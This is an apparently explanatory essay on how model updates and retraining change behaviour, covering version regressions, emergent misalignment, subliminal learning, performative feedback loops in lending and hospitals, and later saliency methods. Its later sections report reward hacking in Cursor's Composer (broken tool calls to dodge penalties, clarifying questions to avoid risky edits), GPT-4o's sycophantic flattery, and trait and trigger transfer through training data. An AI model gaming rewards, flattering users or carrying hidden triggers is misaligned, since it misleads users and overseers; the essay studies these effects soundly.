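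Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried sending it 10% of requests. To choose them, they looked for signals that predict negative flips in five updates of open models, and found that no signal worked best in every case. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated among the answers the old model had been unsure of, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weakest in programming.

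In three examples, the researchers compared the number of flips repaired by going back to the old model's answers with the number of the new model's correct answers lost by doing so. Only one example showed a clear net gain, of about three in 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points). They had also chosen the signal for going back after seeing the results. The evidence so far hardly justifies the expense of running two models.

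### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of change between versions of a chatbot. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, the March version of GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

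All 500 numbers in the original study were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the update had changed the model's behaviour, but that the original study gave no evidence that the model had lost any ability. They made a similar objection to the programming test, which checked only whether an answer ran exactly as written. The June version failed when it added explanatory text around the code, even if the code was correct.

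Chen and colleagues' revised version tests the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 gave only its answer, and its average reply length fell from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from the missing steps, which supports the view that the model's behaviour had changed.

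The two sides also chose different composites, which may explain why they disagree about the March version. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a factor below 30. The March version could have classified the easy composites correctly and defaulted to "prime" for the rest.

Knowing that the model still has the ability is little help to a user whose prompt has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and point out that such an update can break software that companies have already released.

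### Changes between newer versions

Language models often give different answers when someone repeats a question, so a change seen in a single trial may be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to each model ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two open models from Meta, the average score rose by 1.6 points. The newer version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it scored lower in physics. Asking each question only once missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar pattern between versions 2.5 and 3, with the newer version scoring lower in law. The evidence for that loss is weaker, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many apparent losses overall.

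Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did the same for newer commercial models from OpenAI, with 50 trials per question. They counted a question as changed only if the probability of a right answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
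| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison contains both gains and losses. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the shares would probably be smaller on easier questions.

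They also scored the instruction-following answers in two ways, which helps with the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised. The update to 5.6 Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 under a looser method that ignored certain differences in formatting. The newer model had therefore become worse at producing the exact format, which would cause a program that needs that format to fail, but its ability to meet the other requirements had hardly changed on average.

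The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to grade how well documents answered search queries. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and kept a simple prompt, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong. They describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it fits their accuracy figures only as a share of all grades. The newer model therefore wrongly graded nearly half of the items the older one had graded correctly. With a prompt that broke the task into separate questions, the same replacement slightly raised accuracy. A smaller update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, turned only 2.3% of grades from right to wrong under the simple prompt.

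Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 online model services every hour for over four months and detected 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available parameters, which customers might have expected to stay the same. The method compares the probabilities a model gives to its next word, so it can detect a change but cannot show whether the answers got worse.

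### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the chatbots then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against the values its developers tried to give it.

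Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as teaching material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses that the harmful and educational sets had nearly identical text and differed only in implied intent. A reviewer reading the harmful set could have spotted the flaws in the code, but would have found nothing to suggest that the model would behave differently on other subjects.

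Replications disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work that found it across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning trained only a very small added module. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared secure and insecure code on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion). Three others showed it in one training run but not in a second. Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and the usual scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

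One explanation is that the model already contains a pattern for a harmful character, or persona, and that fine-tuning on bad advice or bad code strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found such a pattern, before any fine-tuning, in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When the researchers removed the pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports related evidence from attention heads, the network components that move information between words. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every misaligned model it examined.

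The original model also affects where the harm appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from the model's activations before fine-tuning which questions would later get misaligned answers. They also looked for training schedules that would fit the narrow data equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread is surprising when judged by how similarly the original model already represents the training examples and the unrelated questions. It also cites work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. That would fit with simplicity bias, since "be harmful" may be a simpler rule than "be harmful only when writing code". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause of the spread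 as contested.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader would find no sign of it, unlike insecure code, where a careful reader could see that something was wrong. This effect is called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" copy of the same original model trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction, and afterwards names the cat as its favourite animal more often.

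A short calculation explains how numbers can carry a preference. Let the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let $\delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

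$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's parameters therefore move partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the original proof covers only the first step near the shared starting point. Later steps can fit the teacher's numbers while moving the parameters in directions unrelated to the trait.

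The calculation requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, and experimental results are consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher built on a different model, OLMo. The student named the cat in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training, and results for dogs and tigers did not rise either.

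Other studies have transferred more traits through more kinds of material. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) passed on animal preferences through eight new kinds of task, even after fixed rules and a second language model had both been used to remove references to the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred an improved ability to count letters, a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment, but found that the effect depended on the precise setup. The student may not copy the trait exactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 favourite colours, students often picked up related preferences as well.

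Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small added module, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. A Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but the effect was weaker at much lower and much higher ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the standing instruction at the top of each conversation. When they removed that instruction for the test, the preference for wolves was only 12.9%. They could not check whether the same limits apply to the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

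Several proposed mechanisms for subliminal learning may describe the same process at different points in the network. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two of them. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of traits to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers, and excluding those positions from training mostly prevented the transfer. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. A third proposal is that raising the probability of one word also raises the probability of certain numbers, because they share part of the output layer. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that this account and the vector account describe the same mechanism.

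A developer who trains a new version on text from the previous one, starting from the same base model, meets the main condition for subliminal learning. Reading or filtering the text offers little protection, but rewording it might. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Paraphrasing would probably not prevent emergent misalignment, because reworded examples can still show the same harmful intent.

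## What happens when a model learns from the results of its own actions

A deployed model helps to produce the training data for its next version, because people respond to its actions and their responses become data. The next model then acts on the patterns in that data, and the cycle repeats as a *feedback loop*. In the gravel bay, for instance, divers might check only the objects that the sonar model marks as likely mines. If the model misses a mine on bare gravel, nobody labels it, and retraining can't correct the mistake. In ordinary drift, the world changes independently of the model and retraining catches up, but in a feedback loop each retraining can change the data again.

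### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop its standard mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that tells drivers the fastest way home from a concert, and so many of them take that road that it jams.

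Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Each retraining minimises the average loss on data that the previous model helped to produce:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

If retraining returns the same parameters, the model is *performatively stable*, which means no other model would do better on the data this one produces.

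Whether the sequence settles at such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. The convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large $\gamma$ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two different models each go through one round of retraining, the distance between them changes by a factor of at most

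$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

If this number is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever the model starts. At 0.5, ten retrainings bring the model more than a thousand times closer to that point. To keep the number below 1, the data must react only weakly to the model, and the loss must curve enough that a small change in the data moves its lowest point only a little.

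If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could behave similarly if drivers fill a side road when it predicts the road will be clear, then avoid the road when it predicts a jam. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex in the parameters, though retraining them repeatedly may still settle.

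### Why a settled model need not be a good one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data it produces. They use a biased coin as an example, and the same formulas work for loans. Suppose 60% of one group of applicants and 40% of another would default if the bank's predictions had no influence (invented figures). The bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, so each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual default rate 0.3 points in the same direction.

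For the first group, the bank starts by predicting 60%, and 63% default. It retrains and predicts 63%, then 63.9%, and the sequence settles at

$$0.5 + \frac{0.1}{1-0.3} \approx 64.3\%$$

At this point the prediction matches the outcome. However, the bank would get the lowest average squared error by predicting

$$0.5 + \frac{0.1}{1-2\times 0.3} = 75\%$$

even though only 67.5% of the group would then default. Exaggerating the difference between the groups makes their behaviour easier to predict, which more than makes up for the exaggeration. Neither solution is good for the first group, whose members default more often because of the rates the bank charges them. The loss counts only errors of prediction, so minimising it doesn't protect them.

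Stable and optimal models are close together when the data change little in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is also easier to confirm, because a team only has to check one model against its own data, while confirming that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative.

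Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Let $q$ be the part of the watch time that does not depend on the model, such as the effect of the video's quality. Let $b$ be the strength of the model's influence, and let training include a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. Each new prediction is then

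$$f_{t+1} = \frac{q + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

With $q=1$, $b=2$ and no penalty, the predictions are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, growing without limit. With $\delta=4$ they settle at one third. If $b$ is the same for every video, all the predictions settle at one third of $q$, so they rank the videos by quality but are on the wrong scale. Hardt also shows that, under this assumption, the team can calculate $b$ from three successive models by comparing the sizes of the two changes between them.

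The ranking can go wrong if the influence differs between videos, a case that Hardt's formulas also cover. For example, if one video has $q=1$ and $b=0.5$ and a worse one has $q=0.8$ and $b=2$, their predictions at $\delta=4$ settle at 0.22 and 0.27, so the worse video ranks higher. Even where the ranking is right, $q$ may not be what the designers want. If people watch shocking videos for longer whatever the platform recommends, $q$ includes shock as well as quality, and retraining will converge on one as readily as the other.

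### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Hospitals use models to change outcomes, so a successful model distorts the data later used to retrain it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for septic shock. The alarm predicts that a patient's blood pressure will soon fall, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure stays up. The patient's record now contains the warning signs followed by a good outcome. A model trained on many such records would underestimate how dangerous the signs are without treatment.

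In an invented ward, 40% of patients with certain signs would deteriorate if nobody treated them early. Doctors treat more of these patients when the predicted risk is higher, so that a prediction of 40% prevents 40% of the cases. The share that deteriorates, which becomes the next model's prediction, is

$$p_{t+1} = 0.4\,(1-p_t)$$

The first model predicts that 40% of patients will deteriorate, and 24% do. The retrained model predicts 24%, so doctors treat fewer patients and 30.4% deteriorate. After several more rounds of retraining, the predictions settle at 28.6% and match the ward's records. Fewer patients would have deteriorated if the ward had kept the first model, even though its prediction looked 16 points too high.

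If doctors act on a fixed threshold, the predictions may never settle as the model is retrained. Suppose doctors give early treatment to every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%, and this prevents half of the cases. The first model predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, and treatment brings the group's recorded rate down to 20%. The next model therefore predicts 20%, so nobody in the group gets early treatment and the rate returns to 40%. The cycle then repeats, with the group missing early treatment under every second model.

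In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the loop with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided a Boston hospital's intensive-care records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict deaths in one period, simulated its use in the next, and changed some recorded deaths to survivals as if its warnings had saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each retraining, they reset the alarm threshold so the model would still catch 90% of deaths.

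In the mildest version, 5% of the model's correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the model raised false alarms for 73% of survivors, compared with 56% for a model that had not influenced anyone (a specificity of 0.27 versus 0.44). The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

The prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also turned 1% of the model's correct "safe" predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them safe. A model that has to catch 90% of deaths must raise many more alarms if some of the patients who died had looked healthy. Vaid and colleagues describe the comparison model as working under laboratory conditions, which suggests its data included no such deaths. If so, the figures combine the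 effects of prevention and neglect.

The peer-reviewed version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023), reports a loss of 9% to 39% of the original specificity after one retraining. It also reports that one model can damage the data for another. The researchers simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, and so prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model trained on those records to predict deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A hospital could therefore have this problem with a model it has never deployed.

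### Predictions that come true because people believe them

A false alarm can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Doctors then give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the record matches the prediction. Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays by changing the outcome to death whenever the model raised a false alarm and the doctor believed it. False alarms became more common with every update if doctors always believed the model, and increased more slowly if doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

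The problem could go undetected with the usual performance measure, AUC. In one experiment with logistic regression, the AUC hardly changed while the false alarm rate climbed. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but more of them crossed the alarm threshold. The researchers had reset the threshold at each update to keep the false alarm rate at 20%, but the records they used already contained the false deaths.

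The loop also reverses some of the usual advice about retraining. Training on the latest year alone helps a model follow drift, but it was among the worst policies here because a larger share of those records came from patients whom the model had influenced. Small updates on only the newest batch did worst. Refitting on all records, including those from before deployment, slowed the rise in false alarms. The loop also made a model updated every year perform worse than one left unchanged since 1997, although the yearly updates were better without the loop.

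Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case. The two clinical loops call for different precautions, because a retrained model underestimates the danger when an alarm prevents deaths and overestimates it when the alarm leads people to abandon treatment. A hospital that doesn't record how doctors responded to each prediction will have trouble telling which is happening.

A model can harm patients while its measured performance holds steady. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses such models and finds that a fall in performance may indicate a benefit. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that a model looks less accurate the more bad outcomes it helps to prevent. One remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy only on them, but this may put those patients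 at risk once doctors rely on the model.

Hospitals can also leave affected patients out of the training data. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping everyone for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. Vaid and colleagues dropped patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, but this did not fully restore the retrained model's performance. Dropping patients this way also removes many of the sickest, from whom a model can learn the most. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict what would happen under a stated treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. Such a model could estimate the 40% risk without treatment, even in a ward where treatment keeps the recorded rate at 24%.

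Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but developers of live systems have the same concern. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses SPARRA, a risk score used in Scotland. Family doctors can see scores from version 3 and may act on them, which could affect the performance of version 4.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

The hospital models influenced their data as a side effect. Reinforcement learning from users goes further by searching for whatever outputs raise a score based on people's reactions. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. The companies that trained the models have described three cases in detail. Outsiders could observe some of the behaviour, but only the companies could inspect the rewards and training data, so their explanations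 are harder to check than the behaviour.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands. The team gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

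The main advantage of training a model on the results of its own actions is that real users replace simulated ones, which are hard to build accurately. Retraining quickly also helps, because almost all the training data then come from the version being trained. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the improved Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions the model trained on, so those gains may partly reflect code that only seems better to users.

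Training also produced two reward hacks. To do its work, Composer issues tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The reward's purpose was to favour useful work, but a broken call let the model escape a penalty on a task where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example in effect earns 0 (the real values are not public). If the chance of success is $p$, an honest attempt earns on average

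$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

which is below zero whenever $p$ is less than one half. On every such task, the broken call scored better. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then earns −1, and an honest attempt can't do worse.

In the other hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. The designers wanted it to ask when a request was unclear, but part of the reward came from its edits, and asking a question instead of editing avoided any penalty for a bad edit. The reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not report how they found the broken calls, or how long either habit lasted.

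### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wanted the ratings to measure the quality of replies, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the reward also favoured agreement.

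OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weighting can have a large effect of this kind. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9 (invented figures). If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight 1, the flattering reply wins when

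$$0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > 0.5$$

Training favours the frank reply at $w=0.45$ and flattery at $w=0.55$. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

The update generally scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

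The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, after the fault had been in public use for about three days, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the product had 500 million weekly users and that the company had concentrated too much on short-term feedback. Users can press thumbs-up as soon as they read a flattering reply, long before they find out whether the advice was any good.

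The case also fits the limit of Hardt's result. People like being agreed with whichever model they use, so this preference belongs to the stable part of the signal. Retraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore settle on a model that agrees with users, even if the model had no influence on what they like.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a milder fault that took much longer to trace. OpenAI had trained models to adopt ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality by rewarding playful, enthusiastic language. The reward also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which no one had intended. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, replies that mentioned a goblin or gremlin tended to score higher than replies to the same task that didn't.

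The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked the team to include it in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not find the cause.

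Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first saw the pattern. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data.

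The remaining third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. As with emergent misalignment, a change trained in one context had spread to others. OpenAI also describes a second way the habit spread. Replies containing the words became examples for later training, so the next model used the words more readily. This does not require any involvement from users, because the examples are the model's own text.

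By the time a team has traced a fault, the next model may already have learned it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, and the fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned them. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the words but leaves the learned tendency in the parameters, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to switch the instruction off.

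### Whether users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that games the score gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs where the reward fails to capture what users want.

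The argument works best for faults that users notice and dislike, provided that evidence of their dislike reaches the people who can fix the reward. When Cursor's model made broken tool calls, users whose tasks stalled were presumably annoyed, but the team was discarding those examples, so the annoyance had no effect on training. In the case of the clarifying questions, the company credits its own monitoring of the edit rate and does not mention complaints.

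GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample, because many users liked the fault. Their approval was part of the reward, and it was also why OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts. Wider use still helped to expose the problem within days, and OpenAI was reading user feedback when it decided to withdraw the model. The reward had included thumbs-up ratings of single replies, but not complaints about a week of flattery. Complaints also started the goblin investigation, but they were about the model's familiar manner, and the search included goblins only because an employee was curious about them.

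Users cannot see some faults when they respond. Suppose Composer writes code that works but contains a security flaw. The programmer keeps the edit without complaint, so it counts as a success on both of Cursor's published measures of user satisfaction. If someone discovers the flaw two weeks later, a company that releases a version every five hours could by then have trained and replaced about 67 versions, rewarding each for similar code. Jackson and colleagues say that users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work. That would help with visible flaws, but code with a hidden security flaw could still be rewarded.

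## How to find out which features a model relies on

Finding faults that users can't see requires examining the model itself. If the examiner suspects a particular feature, such as the weed in the gravel bay, an experiment can usually show whether the model uses it. Finding the features it uses that nobody suspects is much harder.

### Testing a cue that somebody suspects

An *intervention test* changes one cue and holds everything else fixed. To test whether a model relies on weed, an engineer records its output on a sonar image of an object on bare gravel. She then edits weed into the image without changing the object and compares the model's new output with the first. She repeats this on many images because the effect of the weed may depend on the rest of the image.

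The gravel-bay model, with a weight of 1.39 on shape and 2.94 on weed, would give these probabilities of a mine:

| Object's shape | On bare gravel | Among weed |
|---|---|---|
| Like a mine | 17.5% | 98.7% |
| Not like a mine | 1.3% | 82.5% |

Adding weed raises the probability by 81 percentage points for either shape. Changing the shape moves it by only 16 points on either seabed. The model therefore uses both features, but mostly the weed.

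Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, count changed answers instead. Applied to the weed, their score is

$$P(\text{answer is "mine" with weed added} \mid \text{answer was "harmless" without it})$$

They treated a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue they tested. The sonar model scores 1 for weed, and 0 for shape because shape never changes its answer. A team that counted only changed answers would conclude that the model ignores shape, so the team should also record the model's probabilities.

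Editing an image can also give misleading results. Pasted weed may have sharp edges that no real sonar image contains, and the model may react to those. The engineer can check for this by pasting in something else of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches between X-rays. If removing a cue has no effect, the model may still rely on it, because another cue may carry the same information. For example, a model that raises the alarm for either weed or shallow water will still raise it after the weed is removed from a picture taken in the shallows.

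When a cue is hard to edit, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, a team can instead compare the model's accuracy on cases where the cue and the answer agree with its accuracy where they disagree. In the gravel bay, the two figures are 100% and 0%. But the two disagree for only one object in 20 there, so divers would have to check about 2,000 objects to find 100 such cases. The comparison is also weaker evidence than an edit, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Mines on bare gravel, for example, might have lain there longer and be half buried, which would make them harder to recognise even for a model that ignored weed.

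Researchers can test a model on data from another site without first suspecting a particular feature. If accuracy falls and the new cases are no harder, the model probably relies on something that does not carry over to the new site. The fall doesn't identify the feature, though, and a good result proves little if both sites share a misleading feature.

A team that can train a model twice can change the training data instead of the test picture. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks in pairs from the same starting parameters, on the same images in the same order. The cue matched the class in nearly all of one network's images and was random in the other's, so any systematic difference between the two came from the cue. This method also measures how much of the core feature a network failed to learn because it could use the cue instead, which editing a single picture cannot do.

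### Heatmaps

A *saliency map*, or heatmap, gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the output. In one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, the computer starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the value at each neuron among the neurons that fed into it until it reaches the pixels. The pixel scores $R_p$ then add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method on an older kind of image classifier, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures of horses, the highest scores were in the bottom left corner, on a tag giving the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing pictures.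 Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", but hardly affected a deep network trained on the same collection. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

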